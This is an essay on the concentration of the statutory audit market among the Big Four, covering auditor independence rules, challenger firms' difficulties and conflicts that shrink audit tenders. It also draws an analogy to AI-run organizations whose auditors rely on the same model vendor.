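# Audit market concentration and the shortage of independent verifiers

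## What an audit checks and what makes an auditor independent

A statutory audit is an examination of a company's accounts by an outside firm, required by law for larger companies. Four firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC (the Big Four), audit nearly all large listed companies. Each also sells consulting, tax and other services to many of the companies it might audit, and a firm that does too much other work for a company cannot be its auditor. A large company that wants a new auditor can therefore have only one or two eligible firms to choose from. Something similar may be happening with AI. Few bodies can evaluate the developers of the most capable systems, and few companies supply the leading models, so a body that checks an organization may rely on the same supplier as that organization. How far the comparison holds depends on what an audit is for and what independence means.

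### What an audit is for

In Britain, for example, the Companies Act requires every company to submit its annual accounts to an external auditor unless it is exempt, as small and dormant companies can be. The auditor writes a report to the company's shareholders, and a public company presents that report at its general meeting.

Hardly anyone reads an audit report, but the UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Statutory audit services market study* (2019) put the number of people who depend on audits, directly or indirectly, in the tens of millions. These people have pensions or savings in companies, work for them or supply them, and at some point someone relied on the companies' accounts to make a decision.

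Large companies bring in an outside auditor because their owners do not run them. Shareholders want managers to act in their interest but see only part of what the managers do, mostly through accounts that the managers prepare. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. If an independent firm verifies the accounts, shareholders can put some trust in the figures, and managers who know that the figures will be accurate have more reason to run the business for the shareholders.

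An audit checks whether a company gives an accurate picture of its finances, and a company with accurate accounts can still go bankrupt. Auditors often attribute public anger after a collapse to an "expectation gap" between what people think an audit covers, such as catching fraud, and what auditors have a duty to do. EY told the Competition and Markets Authority that this gap was the fundamental cause of public concern. The regulator accepted that the gap exists but not that it excuses audits that fell short of the existing standard. That seems right, because a dispute about how much auditors should look for does not explain why they so often failed to press managers on the things they did look at.

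### The company chooses the checker and pays it

The audit exists to protect shareholders from managers, and shareholders formally appoint the auditor by vote. At a public interest entity (in UK and EU law a listed company, bank or insurer), the audit committee, a group of non-executive directors, runs the tender, compares the bids and recommends a firm. Shareholders very rarely reject the recommendation, so the committee in effect chooses the auditor. The company pays for the audit.

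The *Code of Ethics* (2026) of the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) classes any fee that an auditor negotiates with, and receives from, its client as a threat to the auditor's independence. It adds that the people who use accounts generally recognise and accept the practice.

The audit committee is supposed to make it acceptable for a company to choose its own auditor, because the committee's members do not manage the company and their job is to look after shareholders' interests. The Competition and Markets Authority thought this only a partial solution. It asked 35 companies in the FTSE 350 (the 350 largest listed in London) for the internal papers from their latest audit tender, and 24 provided them. All 24 listed technical capability among their criteria, 23 listed "cultural fit", "chemistry" or something similar, and nine listed scepticism or a readiness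 to challenge management. In one tender, the winning firm scored poorly on "challenge and tension" after a conversation about accounting treatments, which the company noted had not been difficult. The firm then made up nearly all the lost points on "culture and style".

KPMG objected that 24 tenders are a small sample. It and Deloitte also argued that "fit" need not mean docility, since an audit team has to work with the company's finance staff for months. They have a point about the word, because one committee had listed courage and integrity under cultural fit. But their argument is weaker against the other finding, that 15 of the 24 companies listed what they wanted in an auditor without mentioning challenge, which is most of what shareholders need from one.

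Once the auditor is in place, the committee cannot easily see how good the work is. It forms an impression by talking to the auditors about the riskier areas. Several investors complained that committees also lean on feedback from the company's executives, the people being examined.

### The firms that do the checking

Each of the Big Four is an international network of national firms that share a brand. The member firms have experience working together across borders, so a multinational can often appoint a single auditor for its whole business. They also sell non-audit services such as consulting, tax advice and valuations. The Competition and Markets Authority said one of the audit market's deep-seated problems was that audits were carried out by firms whose main business was not auditing.

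### Independence in fact and in appearance

Accountants distinguish two senses of independence. Independence in fact, which ICAEW calls independence of mind, is a state of mind in which an auditor can reach a conclusion free of influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances so significant that a reasonable and informed outsider would probably conclude that the auditor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had suffered. (For statutory audits in the UK, accountants follow a separate Ethical Standard from the Financial Reporting Council, the audit regulator, which wrote it to adhere to the principles of the international code for accountants.)

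An auditor can be independent in mind but not in appearance, or the reverse. An auditor who owns shares in a client fails the test of appearance, even if the shares would never influence her judgment. Another may have no ties to the client but believe whatever the finance director tells her. Rules mostly address appearance, presumably because regulators can check shareholdings but not states of mind.

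ICAEW sorts the dangers into five threats:

- self-interest, where a financial or other interest sways the accountant's judgement;
- self-review, where accountants have to evaluate work that they or their own firm did earlier;
- advocacy, where they promote the client's position so far that they lose objectivity;
- familiarity, where a long or close relationship makes them too sympathetic;
- intimidation, where pressure, real or perceived, deters them from acting objectively.

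A verifier is whoever checks a report on behalf of people outside the organization that produced it. A coarser division is more useful for comparing auditors with other kinds of verifier. It is based on three possible connections between the verifier and the party it checks: the client's money, other business with the client, and shared sources of error.

Every auditor paid by the client it audits depends to some extent on that client's money, but how much this matters varies. A client that provides a tenth of one office's income has more influence over the partner there than over the firm as a whole. ICAEW tells auditors to consider how significant the client is to the firm, the office and the individual partner, and whether an independent third party, such as a regulator, sets the fee.

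An auditor may also have other business with the client, which the audit does not require. It might be the client's tax adviser, sell a product jointly with it, or have designed the computer system that produces the figures. The auditor then risks losing that extra income if it challenges the client, and sometimes it has to criticise its own earlier work. A conflict of interest usually means a tie of this kind, whether financial, commercial or personal, that gives a verifier a reason to favour the party it checks, or appears to. The standard example is Enron, the American company that collapsed after misreporting its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it, according to a *Financial Times* commentator whom the Competition and Markets Authority quotes.

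An auditor can repeat a client's error without any motive or pressure to do so if both rely on the same source. Suppose a bank values its mortgages with a house-price index, and its auditor tests the valuation against the same index. If the index is wrong, the auditor will agree with the bank in good faith. Moving the audit to another firm that uses the same index would not fix the problem. Statisticians call this correlated error, meaning that two systems are wrong about the same cases more often than they would be by chance.

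Audit rules mainly restrict what an auditor may sell to its client, what shares it may hold and how long it may serve that client. Parts of the code come close to addressing the risk that an auditor and its client make the same error. ICAEW warns accountants against automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it, and says that undue reliance on technology can compromise objectivity. These warnings concern accountants who trust their own tools too much, and don't address the case where the client has the same tools.

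The self-review threat is a closer fit, because it concerns one source both making a judgement and checking it. But the definition covers only judgements made within the accountant's own firm or employer. The rules on business relationships deal with technology that passes between auditor and client. An auditor that licenses software from its client on ordinary commercial terms usually creates no threat, and one that sells software to a client may have to meet the restrictions on non-audit services. An outside supplier that sells to both does not fit these descriptions easily.

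### Organizations in which AI agents do the work

Such a supplier becomes more important if software does the bookkeeping as well as the arithmetic. In an AI-run organization, AI agents do most of the work and write most of the reports that people rely on. The reporter is the organization, or the AI system within it, that produces the report to be checked. In an ordinary audit, the company is the reporter and the audit firm is the verifier. The model vendor supplies the general-purpose AI model on which other organizations build their systems, and it may supply that model to the reporter, the verifier or both.

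Estimates of how much of their own work organizations now give to agents depend a good deal on what is counted. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people that the consultancy McKinsey ran in May and June. It defines agents as AI systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. Among respondents from organizations with revenue above $1 billion, 40 per cent said their organization was scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller organizations the share stayed at 22 per cent.

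The numbers are much lower for individual business functions. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that, in the same survey, 12 per cent of respondents had agents at scale in IT, 11 per cent in knowledge management, 10 per cent in software engineering and 3 per cent in manufacturing, the lowest of all functions. The figure for strategy and corporate finance, the category closest to a company's accounts, must therefore be between 3 and 10 per cent. These figures count organizations that have adopted agents, and the share of the work that the agents do could be far smaller.

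Other surveys suggest that it is. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69 per cent of firms used AI, that the executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and that nine in ten saw no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. Tata Consultancy Services, an IT company with an interest in the subject, surveyed more than 1,300 executives and found that 10 per cent of organizations let agents make decisions in several business functions without a person's approval, according to Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека*.

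The AI companies themselves are at the far end. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that its agents' working hours overtook those of its human staff in March 2026. By August, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, employee-directed agents were working about six hours for every human hour, and 19 in the research teams. These are the company's own figures, and hours are a loose measure of work. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* notes from the same report that Anthropic's agents spend around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person to respond. Accounting has changed less than programming. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the number of invoices each accounts-payable employee processed rose 1.4 times, while the number of code changes each engineer submitted rose about fivefold.

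Anthropic's customers have mostly not replaced people outright. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's economists interviewed people at 58 American businesses that use Claude. Only two of the businesses had eliminated a role and laid someone off as a result, though two thirds said they were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI, as Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026) reports. The six AI-based start-ups that gave an estimate said they would need four times the staff without AI, on average. The sample is neither random nor representative, so the proportions should not carry much weight.

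None of these sources describes a large organization run entirely by AI agents, so an AI-run organization that needs an auditor is, for now, an extrapolation. The closest example is a start-up with a quarter of the staff it would once have needed, and a small enough start-up may be exempt from statutory audit.

A hypothetical distributor of medical equipment uses AI agents to keep its ledger, and they run on a model from vendor A. One agent reads a contract under which a hospital pays up front for a scanner and five years of maintenance, and it books the whole sum as this year's revenue. It should have spread the maintenance revenue over the five years, so this year's reported profit is too high. The auditor's software, which also runs on A's model, selects that contract for testing, reads it the same way and raises no query. The auditor owns no shares in the distributor, sells it nothing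 else and earns only a small part of its income from the audit fee.

Suppose each system misreads one such contract in twenty. Both would misread the same contract about once in 400 if their errors were statistically independent, but once in twenty if they always made the same errors, in which case the second reading would catch nothing. Two products built on the same vendor's model presumably fall somewhere in between. This auditor has no financial or other business ties that would compromise its independence, but it is unclear how much shareholders should rely on its agreement with the ledger.

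## How few firms audit large companies and why others stay small

### From eight firms to four

In the mid-1980s eight international firms dominated the audit of large companies: Arthur Andersen, Arthur Young, Coopers & Lybrand, Deloitte Haskins & Sells, Ernst & Whinney, Peat Marwick Mitchell, Price Waterhouse and Touche Ross. Peat Marwick merged in 1987 with KMG, a network strongest in continental Europe, to form KPMG. KMG was not one of the eight, so the number stayed the same until two mergers in 1989 reduced it to six. Ernst & Whinney joined Arthur Young to form Ernst & Young (now EY), and Deloitte Haskins & Sells joined Touche Ross to form the firm now called Deloitte. Price Waterhouse and Coopers & Lybrand became PwC in 1998, which left five. Arthur Andersen broke up in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, and the remaining firms, now known as the Big Four, took over most of its clients.

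KPMG and Ernst & Young also announced a merger in 1997, which would have reduced the number further, but they abandoned the plan a few months later.

The firms merged partly because clients expanding abroad wanted an auditor with offices in the same countries. A bigger firm could also spread the cost of training, manuals and computer systems over more audits. Each network consists of separate national firms, and these did not always follow the international merger. In Britain, Deloitte Haskins & Sells joined Coopers & Lybrand rather than Touche Ross, so Deloitte's British firm descends mainly from Touche Ross.

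Of the four firms that disappeared, three merged into rivals and one, Andersen, collapsed. No outside firm has joined the group since 2002.

### Shares by number, by size and by fees

The Big Four's share of the UK audit market depends on which companies are included and whether it is measured by audits or fees. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK audit regulator, reports in *Audit market and competition developments* (2025) that in 2024 the Big Four carried out 60 per cent of the audits of public interest entities (PIEs) and 87 per cent of FTSE 350 audits. They earned 98 per cent of FTSE 350 audit fees.

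Most of the difference comes from the size of the clients. A small listed company is a PIE, so its audit counts as much as an oil company's in the first figure. Even within the FTSE 350, the average energy company paid £13 million for its 2024 audit, while the average company in the lowest-paying sector paid £1.1 million. Ten companies paid 31 per cent of the index's total audit bill of £1.37 billion, an average of about £42 million each.

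Audit firms outside the Big Four that compete to audit listed companies, such as BDO and Grant Thornton, are usually called challengers. On these figures, the challengers had about 45 FTSE 350 clients, which paid them roughly £27 million in total, or about £600,000 per audit. The Big Four averaged more than £4 million per audit.

The count of PIE audits also exaggerates how much challengers have gained through competition. Their share rose from 22 per cent in 2020 to 40 per cent in 2024, but the Big Four had been shedding small clients for years. Bloomberg Law's *Big Four Firms Halve UK Clients Across 20 Years* (2026) describes an analysis by the data company Adviser Rankings, which found that the Big Four had lost more than half of their UK-listed clients in two decades. The market value of the companies they audited more than doubled in the same period. Mid-sized firms took on much of the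 work the Big Four no longer wanted, and BDO rose from sixth by number of clients in 2005 to second, ahead of EY.

The pattern is the same in the United States. The Big Four audited 51 per cent of the companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *Big Four hold onto their share of SEC market*. Deloitte had 926 of these clients, EY 799, PwC 744 and KPMG 639, and the ten largest auditors together had 65 per cent of the market. The Big Four's share was higher among "large accelerated filers", the SEC's category for companies with the most publicly held stock. Ideagen's *Who audits public companies 2026* (2026) puts it at about 90 per cent. Ideagen compiled both sets of figures.

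American registrants include SPACs, which are shell companies that raise money on the stock market to buy a private business. *Who Audits Public Companies?* (2026), a summary of Ideagen's findings on TheCorporateCounsel.net, notes that SPACs make up 4 per cent of registrants, up from 2.4 per cent in the previous edition. The Big Four audit none of them, so a boom in SPACs lowers the Big Four's overall share even if no operating company changes its auditor.

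| What is counted | Year | Big Four | Other firms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of UK public interest entities | 2024 | 60% | 40% | FRC |
| Fees for those audits | 2024 | 91% | 9% | FRC |
| FTSE 350 audits | 2024 | 87% | 13% | FRC |
| FTSE 350 audit fees | 2024 | 98% | 2% | FRC |
| Audits of SEC registrants | 2025 | 51% | 49% | Accounting Today |
| Audits of large accelerated filers | 2026 edition | about 90% | about 10% | Ideagen |

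For a large company that needs an auditor, the more useful figure may be the number of firms that audit companies of its size. Five firms audited at least one FTSE 100 company in 2024, one fewer than the year before. They were the Big Four and one challenger. Eleven firms had a client in the FTSE 250.

### Measuring concentration

Economists often reduce a set of market shares to one number, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared market shares of all suppliers:

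HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first firm's market share in per cent, s₂ the second's, and so on. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of 100 equal-sized firms scores 100. Squaring the shares gives large firms more weight, so even many tiny firms hardly affect the result.

In 2024 PwC earned 27 per cent of FTSE 350 audit fees, Deloitte and KPMG 24 per cent each, and EY 23 per cent. The squares of these shares add up to 2,410 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration. The other firms' 2 per cent would add at most 4 points, if one firm earned all of it. Under the American antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800.

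A market split equally among four firms would score 2,500 on the index, and one split equally among eight would score 1,250. If the eight firms of the 1980s had split the whole market equally, the index would have roughly doubled since then. The score is much lower when calculated from the number of PIE audits. The Big Four's shares (20, 15, 15 and 11 per cent) contribute 971 points, and the remaining 40 per cent would add only 44 if the 36 other firms split it equally. Their shares are unequal, so the true figure is somewhat higher, but by this measure the market looks moderately concentrated at most.

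Fees seem the better basis for a question about large companies because they reflect which firms do the large audits. But the fee-based HHI of 2,410 understates the problem for some of those companies. The HHI is calculated as if every firm were available to every customer. If two of the Big Four cannot audit a bank because of other work they do for it, the bank has only the other two to choose from, and a market of two equal firms has an HHI of 5,000.

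### Why challengers seldom win large audits

The FRC counted 40 audit firms active in the PIE market in 2024, although only 16 of them carried out more than ten PIE audits. There is no general shortage of firms, but they struggle to take on larger clients.

The Competition and Markets Authority's 2019 study found that companies approached a challenger in about 30 per cent of tenders for large audits, and that challengers bid in fewer than 20 per cent. Challengers won about 10 per cent of their bids, compared with 30 per cent for the Big Four.

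Suppose that one challenger bids in each of 20 tenders out of 100, and none bids in the other 80. At a success rate of one in ten, challengers win two contracts. If they succeeded as often as the Big Four do when they bid, they would still win only six. Most of the gap therefore exists because challengers rarely bid. This is partly because companies approach no challenger in about 70 per cent of tenders, and partly because challengers often choose not to bid. In at least a third of the tenders where a company does approach one, no challenger bids.

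Smaller audit firms stay small partly because they need experience with large companies to win the contracts that would provide it. An audit committee looking for a firm to audit a large insurer will ask each bidder which insurers of that size it already audits. A firm with none has to persuade the committee to be its first, and if it fails, it will face the same question from the next committee. Committee members also cannot easily see how good an audit is, so they rely on reputation. If a Big Four audit goes wrong, they can point out that almost every comparable company uses one of the same four firms, whereas if they had chosen a challenger, shareholders would ask why they took the risk.

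International reach matters most in auditing multinationals, because the firm that signs off a group's accounts has to oversee audit work in every country where the group has a significant business. BDO and Grant Thornton also belong to international networks, but a company with large subsidiaries in Brazil and Indonesia will want to know whether the member firms there can handle them. International reach matters less to a housebuilder or pub chain that operates almost entirely in Britain. This may help explain why challengers have got further in the FTSE 250, whose members tend to be more domestic, than in the FTSE 100.

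Bidding is also expensive. A tender takes weeks of senior staff time, and the losing firms aren't paid for it. If a bid costs £200,000 (a made-up figure), a challenger that wins one bid in ten spends £2 million on bids for each contract it wins, on average, while a Big Four firm that wins three in ten spends about £670,000. The average fee for a challenger's FTSE 350 audit is £600,000, so the challenger would need more than three years of fees to cover its bidding, before paying anyone to do the audit.

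In March 2018 Grant Thornton announced that it would stop bidding for FTSE 350 audits, because the structure of the market made them too hard to win. The decision made sense for the firm, but it left large companies with one fewer of the few challengers they might have considered.

Winning a very large client can also be risky, because the firm has to hire and train people for the work and may have nothing else for them to do if the client leaves. The client also gains influence over the auditor, which is why the FRC's Ethical Standard requires a firm to give up a listed client whose fees regularly exceed 10 per cent of the firm's income. Under that rule, a firm would need income of at least £130 million a year to audit the average FTSE 350 energy company. Most firms in the PIE market probably do not earn that much, although the largest challengers earn well over it.

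Clients can leave for reasons that have nothing to do with the auditor. CPIA, a British organization that comments on audit policy, counted 111 companies that left London's main market in 2025. Firms outside the Big Four audited 41 per cent of them, almost exactly those firms' share of PIE audits. Smaller auditors don't seem to lose clients this way at a higher rate than the Big Four, but each loss affects them more. Of the 40 firms in the market, 24 had ten PIE clients or fewer, so losing one meant losing at least a tenth of their PIE clients.

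The people who choose the auditor may also favour firms they know. Many audit committee chairs trained or worked at one of the Big Four, and the 2019 study considered their background among the difficulties challengers face. The effect is hard to assess, because a former partner may feel more comfortable with her old firm but may also be better than most at noticing when its bid is weak.

KPMG objected that the regulator was treating the results of competition as barriers. It argued that if companies want an auditor with experience, specialists and offices around the world, firms that offer these will win, and the others' low success rate shows only that buyers prefer someone else. The objection is fair as far as the success rate goes, because either prejudice or worse bids could explain a rate of 10 per cent against 30 per cent.

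The objection works less well for the cost of gaining experience. Some economists prefer a strict definition, under which a barrier to entry is a cost that newcomers must bear but established firms never did. The Big Four also had to build up experience, but they gained much of it when there were still eight large firms, and through mergers among them. A challenger today has to gain it while competing with four firms that already audit nearly every company it would like as a client. It could offer a lower price, but a company that spends £4 million on an audit and billions on everything else may not care much about saving a few hundred thousand pounds.

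Neither view predicts much change unless something alters the challengers' size or resources. The FRC's 2025 update attributes the difficulties of even the larger mid-tier firms to the Big Four's scale, deeper expertise and access to investment, and says the pattern is the same in audit markets around the world.

### What has changed since 2019

The challengers have nevertheless increased their share of audits among medium-sized listed companies. Their share of FTSE 250 audits rose from 4.8 to 7.6 per cent in a year, according to IR Impact's *Big four accounting firms maintain hold on FTSE 100, finds FRC data* (2021), when they had no FTSE 100 audits. Umesh's *UK accountancy student numbers rise despite global decline* (2026), citing the regulator's latest statistics, reports that the five largest firms outside the Big Four had nearly 18 per cent of FTSE 250 audits in 2025, up from around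 13 per cent in 2024, a gain of about a dozen clients.

The 2021 and 2025 figures cover slightly different sets of firms, but this can't explain the rise, since the later figure leaves out the smaller challengers. The data are also weakened by their reliance on questionnaires, which 30 of the 33 audit firms with PIE clients answered. The FRC's *Key Facts and Trends in the Accountancy Profession 2026* (2026) warns that the regulator does not check the answers for accuracy. Adviser Rankings independently arrived at a similar figure. Kapoor's *Outside cash helps UK mid sized firms grab listed company audits* reports its finding that mid-sized firms had increased their FTSE 250 share by a third over three years, leaving the Big Four with 83 per cent. The Big Four still audited 97 of the 100 largest listed companies.

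Figures on switching are less encouraging for the challengers. In 2024, 29 FTSE 350 companies changed auditor, all from one Big Four firm to another. For the second year in a row, no company in the index left the Big Four for a challenger. The FRC advises caution because only a limited number of companies are due for a change in any year. Still, if each of the 29 had had a 13 per cent chance of choosing a challenger, in line with the challengers' share of the index, the odds of none doing so would have been about one in fifty. Companies that leave a Big Four firm evidently don't choose at random from the firms that audit the FTSE 350.

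ACCA's *FRC highlights latest trends in accountancy and audit* (2025) reports that firms outside the Big Four carried out 48 FTSE 350 audits, up from 41 in 2023, but the FRC's competition update puts their share at 13 per cent in both years. The two sources use different data, and a difference of a few companies would explain the discrepancy.

A challenger can also gain an audit in the index without winning a tender. If a company that BDO already audits grows large enough to join the FTSE 250, and one that Deloitte audits drops out after a takeover, the challengers' share rises although no company has changed auditor. Some of the 2025 gain may have come this way. The switching figures for that year should help settle whether it did, and the FRC published the last set in December. It matters to a FTSE 100 company that needs a new auditor now whether challengers are persuading large companies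 to switch or growing with their existing clients.

Not all the challengers are growing faster than the Big Four. RSM increased its audit income by 17 per cent in 2024, the most of the eight largest firms, but EY came second with 14 per cent. BDO, the biggest challenger, grew by 8 per cent, more slowly than every Big Four firm except KPMG. In the wider market, the number of registered audit businesses fell by 9 per cent in 2025, to 3,421, according to Umesh.

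Outside investment may help some mid-sized firms, as the title of Kapoor's article suggests, and they will probably need it for technology. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) describes large investments by many firms in audit platforms that make better use of generative AI. This favours firms with more money, but software companies also sell tools that a smaller firm could not develop itself. Buying them may narrow the gap with the Big Four but make several audit firms dependent on the same supplier.

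### The gap in inspection results

The FRC's inspections lend some support to KPMG's argument, because they suggest that the firms companies prefer also do better audits. Its inspectors examined 116 audits in the 2025/26 cycle. At the six largest firms (the Big Four, BDO and Forvis Mazars), 83 per cent of the audits inspected needed no more than limited improvements, compared with 46 per cent at the other firms with PIE clients.

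Inspection results also differ among the six largest firms. In the FRC's inspections, each of the Big Four scored at least 89 per cent for the second year running. BDO scored 50 per cent, the same as the year before, and the FRC called its level of recurring findings unacceptable. BDO is an established firm with more listed clients in Britain than EY, so having many clients is evidently not enough to produce good inspection results. The size and complexity of the clients, or how quickly a firm takes them on, may matter more.

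The 46 per cent is based on very few audits. The inspectors examined 103 at the six largest firms and 13 at all the others, so it must represent six audits out of 13. One more good audit would have added nearly eight percentage points, about as much as the rise from the previous year's 38 per cent. CPIA's *Audit quality remains strong in 2026* (2026) calls the rise from 21 per cent two years earlier encouraging, but the figure was 38 per cent three years earlier and 22 per cent four years earlier. The FRC inspects most of the smaller firms only every three or six years, so the firms in the sample change from year to year, and it warns against reading too much into the trend.

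The gap itself is harder to dismiss. If the 13 audits had been a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 23 to 71 per cent, well below 83. Inspectors in fact choose audits partly for their risk and importance, but that probably doesn't explain much of the difference. At the six largest firms, the FRC also inspected some lower-risk audits and found no significant difference in quality between those and the rest.

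Professional bodies such as ICAEW inspect the same firms' audits of private companies, charities, pension schemes and smaller listed companies. They found no such gap between the six largest firms and the others, rating 92 per cent of audits good or generally acceptable in both groups. The gradings are not identical, but the FRC thinks part of the contrast may come from the size and complexity of the audits and the particular difficulties of PIE work.

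So the smaller firms seem able to audit competently, but they struggle with the kind of client they have the least practice auditing. This evidence gives an audit committee at a large company good reason to be wary of them. If lack of practice is the cause, though, the committee's caution also helps to keep their results poor. The inspection figures cannot show how much of the gap would close if more large companies hired smaller firms.

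## How conflicts of interest reduce the choice of auditor

A large company that doubts that a smaller firm could handle its audit has only the Big Four to consider. Often at least one of them is ineligible, because the law limits what other work an auditor can do for a client and, in Britain and the EU, how long it can remain the auditor.

### The rules that disqualify an auditor

In Britain and the EU, the auditor of a public interest entity may not sell it certain other services, including tax advice and valuations. Its fees for the other services it may sell are capped at 70 per cent of its average audit fee over the last three financial years. If a company paid £3 million, £4 million and £5 million for its last three audits, the average is £4 million, so its auditor can earn up to £2.8 million a year from these permitted services.

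Under the 2024 version of Britain's Ethical Standard, the auditor of a public interest entity can provide only services on a permitted list, according to slides from ICAEW. The restriction covers the client, its UK parent and every business the client controls worldwide. The 2024 version also brought slightly more work under the cap. ICAS's *FRC publishes Revised Ethical Standard 2024* explains that fees for checking the machine-readable tags in an annual report used to be exempt and now mostly count. Some respondents to the consultation worried about the cap's effect on other checks, such as those on companies' climate reports. The FRC (2024) replied that the cap was a matter for the government and that it would pass on their comments.

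A public interest entity must also put its audit out to tender at least every ten years and change its auditor at least every 20. These limits came from EU law and an investigation by the Competition Commission, which reported in 2013. The commission found that 67 per cent of FTSE 100 and 52 per cent of FTSE 250 companies had kept the same auditor for more than ten years. By 2019 more than half of the FTSE 350 had held a tender since the start of 2013, and in the peak year, 2015, 14 per cent of them changed auditor.

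Under the American rule on auditor independence, Rule 2-01 of the SEC (2021), an accountant is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude that the accountant could not judge impartially. Like the code for British accountants, the SEC's guidance warns against self-review and advocacy. It also warns against auditors having a mutual or conflicting interest with the client, or acting as its management. The rule then bans ten kinds of service outright, among them bookkeeping, designing financial computer systems, valuations, internal audit and legal work. Tax advice is not on the list, though the client's audit committee has to approve it in advance. The United States has no equivalent of the 70 per cent cap. An American company can also keep the same audit firm indefinitely, as long as the lead partner steps down after five years and stays away for another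 five.

Under the same rule, an audit firm cannot have any direct business relationship with a client, however small, or an indirect one that is material. The rule makes exceptions for professional services to the client and for ordinary purchases from it. A firm can buy laptops from a computer maker that it audits, but it cannot go into partnership with that company to sell software. The ban extends to the client's directors and officers, and to some of its shareholders. The SEC's *Qualifications of Accountants* (2020) replaced the rule's reference to "substantial stockholders" with owners who have significant influence over the client, according to the law firm Stradley Ronon (2020). The amendments also added transition arrangements for mergers, when an auditor may find that its client is about to own a company that buys consulting from the auditor.

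The business relationships rule matters most to technology companies, because a consulting firm that helps a company sell its products under a joint arrangement cannot also be its auditor. The rule applies only to ties between an auditor and its own client, so an audit firm that sells a product jointly with a software company can still audit the thousands of other companies that use the software.

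### A tender that starts with four firms

Suppose that a listed food manufacturer in Britain has factories in nine countries and considers only the Big Four. Its current auditor has held the job for 20 years, so it cannot bid. Another firm is ruled out because it advises several of the manufacturer's subsidiaries on tax. A third is halfway through replacing the manufacturer's supply-chain software and would rather keep that work than bid, which leaves only one firm to choose from.

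The audit committee cannot appoint the only firm able to bid, because the law requires it to put at least two candidates to the full board and explain which it prefers. It can ask the tax adviser to give up its work, press the software consultants to reconsider, or invite a challenger firm. The firm that can bid may guess that it has no serious rival, because consultants generally know who else is working for the company, and it then has less reason to offer its best partner.

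Conflicts of interest have reduced the number of bidders in real audit tenders. Thomas Cook, the travel company, told the Competition and Markets Authority that Deloitte could not bid for its audit because Deloitte was already its tax adviser. Two firms withdrew from an audit tender at Go-Ahead, a transport company, because of other services they sold to the group.

Rotation removes only one firm, and the company knows years in advance which one it will be. But it removes the one firm that is certain to be eligible. An American company whose other options all have conflicts can stay with its current auditor, while a British company in its twentieth year cannot. On the other hand, a company that never held a tender never used the choice it had, so a contest among three firms every ten or 20 years may still be an improvement. (Whether rotation makes audits better is a separate matter.)

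### Ending other work in time

A firm with a conflict can often become eligible by ending the work that causes it, which people in the industry call "cleaning" the conflict. It first has to find out everything its network does for the company and decide which of those services an auditor could not provide. It then has to finish each one or hand it to someone else.

A firm may have to end its conflicting work before the audit starts. The American rule requires an auditor to be independent during the period the accounts cover, as well as during the audit. If an American company picks a new auditor in spring 2027 for the financial year beginning in January 2028, the new firm has about nine months to end its other work for the company. But if the current auditor resigns in September 2027 and the company needs a new one for its 2027 accounts, a firm that was designing the company's financial computer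 system that spring cannot take over, even if it stopped the work months earlier.

Planned tenders usually allow more time. The request for proposals typically comes about three months before the decision, but companies may start preparing months or years earlier, and they check for conflicts early. Several told the Competition and Markets Authority they had managed conflicts this way. One invited firms to bid on the understanding that the winner would give up other work as necessary, and said this let it choose the best auditor. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, was not convinced that the range of services the big firms sell greatly reduces choice, and thought audit committees should manage conflicts.

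This is harder for a multinational, because the rules also count work done by other firms in the auditor's network. If the network's Brazilian firm earns a large fee advising a subsidiary on tax, it has to give up that work for the British firm to win the audit. It may get some of the audit work in return, but its tax partners lose a client. The subsidiary also needs a new adviser, perhaps in the middle of a dispute with the tax authorities. If it hires another of the Big Four, that firm will have the same conflict at the multinational's next audit tender.

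Some companies do not want to move the work to another firm. One had relied on a Big Four firm for specialist advice for several years and did not think it could switch, so it left that firm out of its audit tender. The authority heard several similar stories. It also found that the ban on certain services was usually a bigger obstacle than the 70 per cent cap.

Firms' own policies can go further than the law. By 2019, EY, KPMG and PwC had committed to selling only essential non-audit services to the FTSE 350 companies they audit, and Deloitte proposed a general ban. The authority thought the commitment would probably reduce choice further. A firm bound by it must give up even work that the rules allow before it can take on an audit.

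### What happened in 250 tenders

The best evidence on how often companies run short of bidders comes from the CMA's *Statutory audit market study* (2018). According to its timetable, the CMA launched the study in October 2018 and published the final report in April 2019, nearly six months before the legal deadline.

The Competition and Markets Authority asked the audit firms for details of every tender they had been involved in since January 2013 and obtained data on 250 FTSE 350 tenders. About 25 per cent had fewer than three competing bidders. Audit committee chairs generally thought three bidders were enough for a competitive tender but worried when they had only two credible bidders. FRC guidance describes three or four as typical.

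The authority called the 25 per cent an upper bound because it knew of cases in which a firm had bid but left the tender out of its reply. KPMG's own analysis was consistent with this. But counting bids can also overstate choice. BDO complained that committees sometimes invited challengers just to increase the number of bidders. A tender with two serious bidders and one such challenger would count as having three.

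The authority looked more closely at the 24 companies whose tender papers it had collected. Most said they had had enough choice, but five (21 per cent) appeared to have been left with two firms. That share is close to the result for the larger group, although with such a small sample the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between about 7 and 42 per cent. The sample is useful because it shows how the other firms dropped out.

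One of the five companies wanted to replace its auditor, but independence rules prevented it from inviting a second firm, and it thought the challengers lacked the necessary global reach. Another company invited five firms, but three declined because they could not confirm that they were independent under the new EU rules. At a third company, the current auditor had to leave, and another firm declined an invitation partly because it audited pension schemes whose money the group managed. The firm expected to have to give up some of those audits.

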